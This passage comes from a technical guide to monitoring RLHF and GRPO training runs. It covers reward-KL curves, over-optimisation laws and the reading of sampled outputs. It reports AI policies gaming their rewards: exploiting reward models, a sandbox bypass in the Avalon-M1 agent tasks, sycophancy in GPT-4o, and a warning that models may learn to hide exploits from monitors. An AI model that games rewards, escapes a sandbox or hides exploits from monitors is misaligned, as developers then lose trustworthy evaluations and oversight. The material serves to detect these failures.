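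Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on text-based household tasks with a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Each group had only four attempts, but advantages reached magnitudes between 5 and 9 because the software normalised over every step of all four attempts. This meant normalising over up to 200 values, for which the maximum possible magnitude is about 14.

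When all four attempts failed, their rewards differed mainly because of the small prediction reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turned this small difference into full-size advantages. So multiplying the prediction reward by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 made no clear difference to the advantages, and all three runs collapsed. The agents learned to stay where nothing changed, which let them predict perfectly, and they completed no tasks.

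The share of groups with identical rewards would not have flagged this, since the rewards differed slightly. Exact ties are also rare with a learned reward model, because its scores usually differ at least slightly. Four nearly identical responses whose scores differ by a rounding error of 0.03 get advantages as large as four whose scores differ by 3. RLHF runs should log the median and minimum standard deviation within groups as well as the share of exact ties.

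If rewards are right-or-wrong and every response has a probability *p* of being right, a group of *n* responses ties with probability *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With eight responses, this is 0.8% when *p* is 0.5 and 43% when *p* is 0.9, so a high share of ties may just mean that the prompts are too easy.

### Value loss, length and EOS rate

Lambert expects the value loss to fall during training, and according to Hugging Face's old guide, it spikes when a run goes wrong. The loss also rises when rewards become more varied, even if nothing is wrong. Dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the targets corrects for this. A result of 1 or more means the value model predicts no better than a constant.

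Response length and EOS rate, the share of responses that end with an EOS token, are most useful together. If responses get longer and the EOS rate stays the same, the policy can still stop, and the likely causes are a reward model that favours length or the way the code averages the loss. If the EOS rate falls as responses get longer, the policy is losing the ability to stop, which can happen when the completion mask leaves out the EOS token. Hugging Face logs the number of EOS tokens, so the engineer has to divide by the number of responses to get the rate. If padding uses the same token, a simple count will include the padding.

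### Why the gradient has vanished

When GRPO's gradient norm falls towards zero, the rewards within each group have usually stopped differing, and entropy helps explain why. Verma distinguishes two failures. In entropy collapse, entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the responses in a group become identical. In advantage collapse, the responses still vary, but all pass or all fail. The remedy for entropy collapse is to change the training settings, for example by raising the upper clip limit or lowering the learning rate. For advantage collapse, it is to use different prompts or larger groups.

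*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how a policy with low entropy can lose its gradient because it writes nearly identical responses, which removes the reward variance. The paper gives the expected reward variance within a group as *p*(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the group size. In the experiments, the variance stayed at 0.20 to 0.21 for a DeepSeek model, about twelve times the value for an overtrained Qwen model. With groups of eight, the Qwen value corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 2%, which would nearly remove the variance even if the responses were all different.

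Counting the distinct responses in each group is therefore useful. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training round in which the policy loss became exactly zero and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The paper attributes this to all four responses to each prompt being nearly identical. But the final entropy was 1.27, as high as in earlier rounds that had trained normally, and a policy with that much entropy per token should write varied text. Different responses with identical scores would also eliminate the gradient, and would fit the entropy better.

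### Which statistics give early warning

Verma writes that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and considers entropy per token the most predictive sign. As a starting point, Verma suggests an alarm when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. The evidence comes from runs with rewards that a program can check.

In Wang's experiments, entropy alone was often a misleading sign of collapse. It dipped to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding and to 0.094 in another that never collapsed. In a third, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. After real collapses, entropy recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52, so someone who checked it only at the end of the run would have missed them.

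The timing of a fall in entropy may help show whether it is dangerous. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) treats a fall as dangerous if it comes before the reward levels off and as fairly harmless afterwards. Wang's third run is a counterexample, since its entropy fell well before its success rate peaked.

Wang got better results by combining three signs: entropy had declined, prediction accuracy was at least 95%, and episodes lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze the rule and applied it once to fourteen others. It caught all three collapses caused by the prediction reward, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised one alarm among eleven runs that looked healthy. That run later scored below the baseline, so the alarm may have been justified. Three collapses are too few to estimate a detection rate, since a rule that caught only half of all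 collapses would catch three out of three one time in eight. Ordinary RLHF also has no prediction accuracy to monitor. Reward spread within prompts could reasonably replace it, because it adds information that entropy and length lack. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), its correlation was only −0.14 with entropy and 0.12 with response length, but 0.63 with task reward.

Engine mismatch may give the earliest warning. Dong and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation of the ratio between the two engines' probabilities. When they gave unlikely tokens the wrong weight in the loss, the mismatch grew clearly while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. In their ordinary GRPO runs, it rose from 0.014 to 0.027 in the mixture-of-experts model but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense model, where the warning would be easy to miss. A wrong reward or a bad prompt template might not affect the mismatch.

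Gradient alignment gives a much later signal. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tracked it with a cosine. In all three seeds near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, the cosine fell to the level of a stable run, then rose only around the time the reward dropped. It was also high early in healthy runs, while the reward was still climbing, so a high value at the start or a long stretch of low values is of little use for predicting whether a run will stay stable.

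## Plotting reward against KL

A plot of reward against reference KL shows whether the policy's movement increases reward, because the slope of the curve is the reward gained per nat of drift. Neither the reference KL nor the update statistics show this on their own.

Plots of reward against training steps don't show how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. A run with half the learning rate gains reward more slowly per step, but it may follow the same reward-KL curve as the faster run. Two runs can also have equal reward at step 1,000 when one has four times the KL of the other.

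Every point on the curve should use the same fixed prompts, or a change in prompt difficulty will look like learning. KL should be in nats per response. Researchers often put √KL on the horizontal axis because an efficient policy's reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL.

The vertical axis should show the reward model's raw score, not the total reward r − β·KL. With β at 0.05, the total rises by 1.5 whether the score rises by 2.0 at a KL of 10 nats or by 1.5 at almost no KL. Huang and colleagues plot the total, the KL and the raw score separately. Separate curves matter even more if β changes during the run. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to steer KL towards a target changes β by up to 2% per batch, so β can double in 35 batches. At 10 nats, doubling β from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the total reward by 0.5 even if the policy hasn't changed.

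### The optimal policy

For a given β, the policy with the highest possible total reward is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π and prompt x,

average score − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The last KL is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy has a lower total. Therefore, no policy with the same reference KL as π* can have a higher average score. Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces the best achievable reward-KL curve.

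An engineer can estimate this curve without training a policy, by sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β). Suppose four responses score −1, 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, which raise the average score from 0.50 to 1.49. The KL is the weighted average of log(4 × weight), or 0.44 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this estimate with PPO on a task where the reward was a sentiment classifier's output, so there was no reward-model error. After 2 million continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, they found a "significant gap" between PPO and the optimum, which longer training largely closed. A run below the optimal curve may therefore just need more training, but a bug becomes more likely if the gap at a given KL doesn't narrow with more steps.

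The estimate works only at low KL. With N samples, the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one response, which gives a KL of log N, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Ziegler and colleagues' policies reached higher KL and higher reward, where estimating the optimum would have required too many samples.

A simple formula provides a ceiling at any KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that

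reward gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

if the reference model's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normally distributed scores, σ is their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. The limit depends only on how the scores are distributed under the reference model, so a better training algorithm can't beat it.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling from the reference model is a more practical benchmark. Its KL from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Mroueh's ceiling at 3.17 nats is 2.52 standard deviations, so best-of-64 reaches about 93% of it.

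The formula is only an upper bound on the KL, although researchers long treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this and gave a counterexample to exactness, a model that writes one of two responses with equal probability. Always choosing the better response gives a KL of at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. For very short answers the error can be large, in which case the best-of-n point belongs further left on the plot.

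PPO normally needs more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain that best-of-n stays close to the reference model, whereas each PPO update starts from an already changed policy. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, estimates that PPO used about ten times as much KL in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. By that estimate, PPO would need around 32 nats to match best-of-64, which uses 3.17. If the reward gain is proportional to √KL, PPO at 3.17 nats should have about a third of the best-of-64 gain, or 0.7 standard deviations.

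A gain near 0.7 at that point is therefore not a concern, but a gain near zero suggests that most of the policy's movement is unrelated to the reward. The learning rate may be too high, the advantages may be mostly noise, or the rewards may be paired with the wrong responses.

### What the shape of the curve suggests

| Shape | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| KL rises, score stays flat | Rewards matched to the wrong responses, or a KL penalty with the wrong sign | Rescore saved responses and compare with the stored rewards; check the penalty's sign |
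| KL rises, score falls | Reward or policy loss with the wrong sign | Repeat the sign test and the second-step check |
| Score rises, KL reads zero | The reference model changes with the policy | Score a saved response with both models |
| Neither moves | Frozen weights, a learning rate of zero, a very large β, or scores with no spread | Check whether the weights changed, then the spread of advantages |
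| Score jumps at some KL | An exploit, or a sudden real improvement | Read responses from before and after the jump |

If the code sorts responses by length before scoring and doesn't restore the order, it can assign rewards to the wrong responses. The distribution of rewards looks normal, but each advantage is unrelated to the response it trains, so the policy moves roughly like a random walk. Squared distance in a random walk grows in proportion to the number of steps, so KL should grow about linearly. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Linear growth is only a hint of this bug, because a KL penalty also slows the rise.

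Mroueh's ceiling explains why a rising score with zero KL points to a measurement fault. It implies that KL must be at least ½·(gain/σ)², so a gain of one standard deviation (σ) requires at least 0.5 nats, and a gain of two requires at least 2 nats. If the logged KL is lower, either it is wrong, the scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, or the scale of the scores has changed.

The average score can jump for a harmless reason when a policy learns to finish within the length limit, because its responses stop receiving the fixed score of −1. A score that jumps above σ·√(2·KL) is more suspicious, because it means the policy is producing responses with scores far outside the range in the reference samples.

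### Over-optimisation and the Gao laws

A run with a smooth, efficient curve can still produce a bad policy, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people, who are too expensive to consult throughout training. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored those policies with both the proxy and gold models.

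The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a response about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34.

With d = √KL, the gold score's gain under reinforcement learning followed

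R(d) = d·(α − β_RL·log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β_RL sets how fast the returns diminish. Both are constants fitted to the data, and β_RL has nothing to do with the KL penalty's β. For best-of-n the formula is d·(α − β_bon·d), with its own constants. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

dR/dd = α − β_RL·log d − β_RL = 0, so d = exp(α/β_RL − 1)

The second derivative, −β_RL/d, is negative, so this point is a maximum. The gold gain is β_RL·d there and falls back to zero at *e* times this distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

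For example, if α is 1 and β_RL is 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which is a KL of about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 60 | 7.75 | 1.40 |
| 148 | 12.17 | 0.01 |

Stopping at a quarter of the best KL gives up only 15% of the possible gain, so it is safer to stop early than late. The best KL is also very sensitive to the constants. Raising β_RL from 0.4 to 0.5 moves it from 20 nats to 7.4, so estimating it from the first part of a run is unreliable. The formula also fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

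Gao and colleagues found that β_RL fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α barely changed, so larger reward models mainly delayed and softened the decline. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the gold score rises two-thirds as fast. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the policy reaching text unlike the reward model's training data, where the proxy and gold scores no longer agree.

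Sources disagree about whether the KL penalty helps. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It acted like early stopping and widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

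### How much drift the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best gold gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The budget therefore grows very slowly with data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL.

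They tested the dependence on M with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

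These experiments used best-of-n and reweighting and did not train a policy. PPO needs more KL to reach the same reward, so a budget of log M nats would probably stop a PPO run too early. The result is more useful for scaling a budget that already works. Tenfold more preference data raises log M by only 2.3 nats.

### An independent measure of quality

An engineer can't use any of these laws to find the peak from the proxy score alone. A policy that improves and a policy that exploits the reward model can produce the same rising curve. In a simplified version of an error pattern from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks the better half of responses above the worse half but reverses the order within the better half. Selecting the top 50% by reward gives a KL of 0.69 nats from the reference, and the selected responses beat a random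 reference response 75% of the time. Selecting the top 10% raises the KL to 2.3 nats and the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.95, but lowers the win rate to 55%.

The plot therefore needs a second curve from a judge that the policy was not trained against. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52B reward model on each half, and used only one to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the held-out one. This method needs no new labels, but it detects only errors that the two models don't share. If labellers rewarded copying, both models will reward it.

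It also helps to measure the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses. Every 50 steps, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracks how often the proxy and a gold model agree on which of two such responses is better, along with win rate and KL. Falling agreement shows that the policy now produces responses that the proxy judges less reliably, which a fixed test set can't reveal.

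The conclusion can depend on when in training the policies are measured. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy against a reasoning judge they had trained for the task. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and had fallen to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained against the same kind of judge without the extra training was at 542, so the trained judge looks better at the peak and worse at the end. Their 32B gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but its accuracy on the policies' own stories is unknown. A gold model's scores can also be wrong on over-optimised text, so people should rate a sample of responses from several points along the curve.

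A model can have a serious problem even when several measures are favourable. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that agreed with almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, offline benchmark results looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new model. Expert testers had said it "felt off", but no evaluation measured sycophancy.

### Objections to KL as the measure of drift

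Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting any reward. A well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a stronger objection by proving that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward at almost zero KL without being any more useful. The table illustrates this with a single exploit that scores far above all other responses, which have equal scores. The last column gives the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses.

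| Extra score of the exploit | Probability under reference | Probability under policy | Rise in average score | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The more extreme the exploit, the less KL the policy needs for the same gain, so a limit on KL gives little protection. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only very unlikely text. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore looks unlikely with those two models, although newer ones may differ.

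χ² stays near 1 in the table because the reward gain can never exceed σ·√χ², whatever the tails look like. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments, including RLHF, and found that χ² often prevented reward hacking better than KL. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a χ² term to the KL penalty and derives guarantees against over-optimisation.

χ² is much harder to use than KL as a logged metric. It equals the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, minus 1. At a KL of 10 nats, a typical response has a ratio of about 22,000, and a few responses with much larger ratios dominate the average. KL is therefore the more practical horizontal axis, and logging the largest log-ratio of any response alongside it gives some warning of rare exploits.

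Neither divergence helps detect an exploit that earns the same reward as a correct answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses to a prompt. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are correct and another 2% fool the grader. If training raises the share of accepted answers from 12% to 90%, the share that fool the grader rises from 2% to 15%. The reward-KL curve would be identical if every accepted answer were correct.

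## Reading samples at fixed intervals

Someone reading the responses can often tell within minutes whether the policy is giving better answers or exploiting the reward model, which a reward-KL curve may not show. Reading also finds faults that nobody thought to measure, as long as the sample includes the faulty responses and the reader would object to them.

### Two high-reward runs with unreadable summaries

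In the two over-optimised 1B runs by Huang and colleagues, the penalty for drifting about 50 and 85 nats lowered the reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points, respectively. Total reward still ended higher than in the sister runs, so the reward model's raw scores must have risen by more than the extra penalty. Huang and colleagues remark that nothing was wrong with the optimisation in these runs.

The win rate below 20% was an ambiguous warning, because the judge, GPT-3.5, also disagreed with the 1B reward model on most ordinary comparisons. The samples made the problem clear, because the policy had started running words together in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

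Once someone has seen a fault like this, it is easy to measure. The string has 42 letters without a space, so logging the length of the longest unbroken sequence of letters would catch the same behaviour in later training runs. Logging response length in tokens might not catch it, because each word can still take one token when the spaces are gone.

### What to save and when to read

Each reading needs a fixed set of about 20 prompts, kept out of training, and a fresh random set. The fixed set shows how the responses to one prompt change over time. The reader also has to study each fixed prompt only once, which saves effort when the prompt is a Reddit post that can be ten times as long as its summary. The random set is needed because 20 prompts cover very little. The policy should sample at its training temperature, because always choosing the most likely token hides less common behaviour.

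For every response, the code should save the exact token ids of the prompt and response, the raw score, the total reward, the reference KL, the length and the training step. Decoded text is not enough because decoding often removes special tokens, which makes a response that ended with an EOS token look like one that hit the length limit just after a full stop. The token ids also show whether a missing space came from the model or the display code, because most tokenisers use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

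Hugging Face's PPO trainer prints a table of prompts, responses and scores with the special tokens visible, although it cuts off long responses. By default it does this ten times per run, or once every 100,000 responses in a run of a million, which is too infrequent early in training. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when a policy will start exploiting its reward, warns that reinforcement learning can find a rare exploit and amplify it rapidly. If a behaviour starts in one response in 1,000 and its odds double every ten steps, it reaches half of all responses after about 100 steps.

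For a run of 1,950 batches, a reasonable schedule is to read samples at steps 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and then every 100 steps. Extra readings whenever the reference KL doubles help when the policy changes faster than expected. The starting policy may already repeat itself or ignore part of the prompt, so a reader who skips step 0 will attribute problems to reinforcement learning that came from fine-tuning.

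### Which responses to read

| Selection | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random responses to fresh prompts | How common a behaviour is |
| Fixed prompts, next to earlier responses | Gradual changes in tone, length or content |
| Highest scores | Text that exploits the reward model |
| Lowest scores | Good answers that the reward model rejects, cut-off responses, broken prompts |
| Largest KL per token | New and unusual wording, even where the score is ordinary |
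| Largest change in score on a fixed prompt | Sudden improvements, exploits and lost abilities |

Ten responses of each kind are enough for a routine reading. Sorting by total KL would mostly return the longest responses, so KL per token is the better measure of change.

The highest-scoring responses deserve the most attention because training reinforces whatever earns high scores. If 10 of 10,000 responses contain an exploit that outscores everything else, the top 20 will include all 10, but a random sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including any.

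Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used this selection in *Avalon-M1* while training teams of agents on 147 sets of tasks with automatic graders. Every one to three days, they took the three best attempts from each set, reconstructed what the agents had built, and checked what it did. In a task to write a database server in Rust, one submission was a short Rust program that launched a server written in Python. The sandbox that should have prevented this had never worked, and the grader had silently run without it. In a graphics task, the top three attempts scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest attempt scored 0.37. They earned most of their points by always reporting an error, which was the expected answer in 93% of the visible tests of one kind.

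Zarov and colleagues also looked for many attempts with exactly the same score. On one task, 53 of 225 attempts had identical scores because they all gave the same constant answer. In RLHF, a cluster at −1 usually means missing EOS tokens, and a cluster elsewhere may mean that the policy is repeating one response or that the reward code is returning a default value. Different grades on nearly identical solutions are also worth looking for, a check that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. With a learned reward model, a large difference between near-copies could indicate a padding or scoring-position fault.

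### How many responses to read

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of responses | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3/*p*. By the same rule, if a reader finds no case in 300 responses, the true share is probably below 1%.

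These figures hold only if the reader notices every case. A reader who notices only half of them has a 22% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of samples after reading 50, and needs to read about 600 for a 95% chance.

They also assume independent samples, but faults often cluster by prompt. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an audit of 4,352 agent runs that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at one task. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger a fault. Reading one response to each of 300 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing it, while reading ten responses to each of 30 prompts gives only a 26% chance. With GRPO, the random sample should therefore include only one response from each prompt's group. If that response shows a fault, the reader should look at the rest of the group.

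A sample large enough to find a fault can be far too small to rank two policies. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

### What readers overlook

Reading samples can miss a fault if the readers like it. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers" copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

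The labellers had a reason to prefer the copied summaries, which were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind from each model, they found 26 and 29 accurate for the copying model, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human examples. But the team had wanted a model that summarised in its own words. A reader who sees only the summary will find it fluent and correct, and has to compare it with the source to notice the copying. Logging the share of sentences that appear word for word in the prompt would show the copying immediately.

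Comparing samples with a trivial baseline also helps. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news articles. A result like that is a reason to check what the labellers are rewarding.

Even when readers notice a problem, they may not be able to name it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of this in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

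The doubts about the update came from what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some testers were concerned about the update's tone and style, and some felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the good results from user tests outweighed these impressions and began the release on April 24. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started a full rollback the next day.

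OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to block future releases on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. An impression is easier to weigh when it is turned into a count. For example, an engineer could write 50 prompts in which the user states something false and count how often the policy agrees. A rise from 10 at step zero to 20 later would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to justify a larger test.

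Readers also overlook habits that are harmless in any one response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which no evaluation or training metric had flagged. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

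Reading alone would probably not have shown this increase. If one response in 1,000 had mentioned goblins before, the new rate would be 2.75 in 1,000, and a sample of 300 would contain fewer than one such response on average. In 100,000 responses, the count would rise from 100 to 275. Comparing word frequencies with those at step zero takes little compute and can reveal habits that no single reader would notice.

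OpenAI found the cause by comparing rewards. Responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. The same comparison works for any suspicious feature in an RLHF run. For each prompt, the engineer subtracts the average score of responses without the feature from the average score of those with it.

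Knowing what bad output usually looks like makes reading faster. Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists stock phrases, repetition, hedging, excessive apologies and needless refusals as common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. However, a reader who has such a list in mind may miss problems that are not on it, such as run-together words.

### Using models to read more

A language model can read far more than a person can. For the Reddit task, 300 posts with their summaries come to at most about 170,000 tokens. Agent runs are much longer, and Dar (2026) argues in *Taxi* that having a model read every run is too expensive in production. Dar's system instead groups similar steps by their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) and uses a model only to name the groups from small samples. It also lets engineers search the full text and turn a known fault into a check that runs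 on new data.

People should still read samples first, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises. In its example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test, and reading low-scoring attempts showed that the model sometimes refused to continue. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. A model that judges meaning can find more, but the paper recommends checking its verdicts against human ones.

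Keyword searches also cannot find something the policy has stopped doing. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an agent that reads 50 to 200 transcripts to form hypotheses. To find omissions, the agent searches for the text that the missing step would have produced and compares runs with and without that text. In RLHF, the same method could show that a policy has stopped asking clarifying questions.

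Reviewing samples can change how a run is trained. *SearchArt* (2026) reports that automated analysis of a search agent's rollouts traced many overlong ones to repetitive, unproductive searching rather than environment faults. The researchers therefore penalised redundant tool use instead of excluding every overlong rollout from training.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether such findings hold up. It trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in two runs, only one of which improved. The reward curves separated at step 9, but the behaviour already differed at step 6, when only the successful policy was learning to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. The difference was found afterwards, by comparing two runs whose outcomes were known. The failed run's behaviour had stayed the same,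 so a reader looking only for changes would have missed the problem.

Yan and colleagues also had a language model summarise the transcripts and propose 14 hypotheses about how the policy had changed. Experts rated these as highly helpful, but only three significantly improved other models' ability to tell early text from late text. The test used 250-token excerpts, which disadvantages hypotheses about long-term strategy. Even so, a convincing description of a change is weak evidence that the change happened.

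Human readers can take the same test. Someone hides the step numbers on 20 pairs of responses, each with one from early in training and one from late, and the reader guesses which is later by looking for the supposed change. A reader guessing at random would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time.

Model judges agree with each other more when they are asked specific questions. In Yan and colleagues' study, giving three judges a hypothesis raised their kappa from 0.04 to 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. "Does this summary copy a full sentence from the post?" is therefore a better question than "Is anything wrong?"

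A good judge will still raise many false alarms about rare faults. Suppose 1% of responses have a fault, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 responses it flags about 9 faulty and 50 sound ones, so a person has to read the flagged responses before anyone acts on them. Agreement between several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias with each other or with the reward model, such as a bias toward long, confident answers. Adding known faults to the sample, such as a copied summary or a summary with its spaces removed, shows which ones the judge detects.

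*SimHack* warns that using the judge's verdicts as a reward can teach a model to hide its exploits from the monitor. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that gives confirmed reward hacking a reward of zero, and reports that such cases stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training. Hidden exploits would also keep the recorded share low. A second judge that doesn't affect the reward, together with some human reading, can check that figure.

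### Pausing a run when nobody is watching

Most runs continue overnight, when nobody is reading samples, as OpenAI's did during the 2019 sign flip. Automatic alarms can catch some simple signs of bad text, including a falling EOS rate, very long strings without spaces, repeated phrases and copied sentences. Their thresholds can be set using samples from step zero and earlier good runs, and the alarms can be tested on saved examples of bad output.

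An alarm can pause the run, or it can save a checkpoint and send a message while the run continues. If a healthy run pauses at midnight and nobody looks until eight, it loses eight hours. If a faulty run continues for those eight hours, it wastes the computing, but the engineer can return to the checkpoint. If these losses are equally bad, pausing is worthwhile only when more than half of alarms indicate real faults.

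Ten alarms that each go off by chance in one batch out of 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms over 1,950 batches. The run should therefore pause only when a large deviation lasts for several batches or two different alarms go off at once. It should then save the weights, the optimiser state and the latest responses, so that the engineer can read what triggered the pause and resume if the text is fine.

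Weaker evidence justifies a pause if other jobs can use the machines in the meantime, or if people see the output as it appears. Ziegler and colleagues sent new responses to labellers throughout some of their runs. Labellers in such a run are already reading fresh samples, so giving them a stop button would take little extra work.

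## Which bugs each check catches and which pass them all

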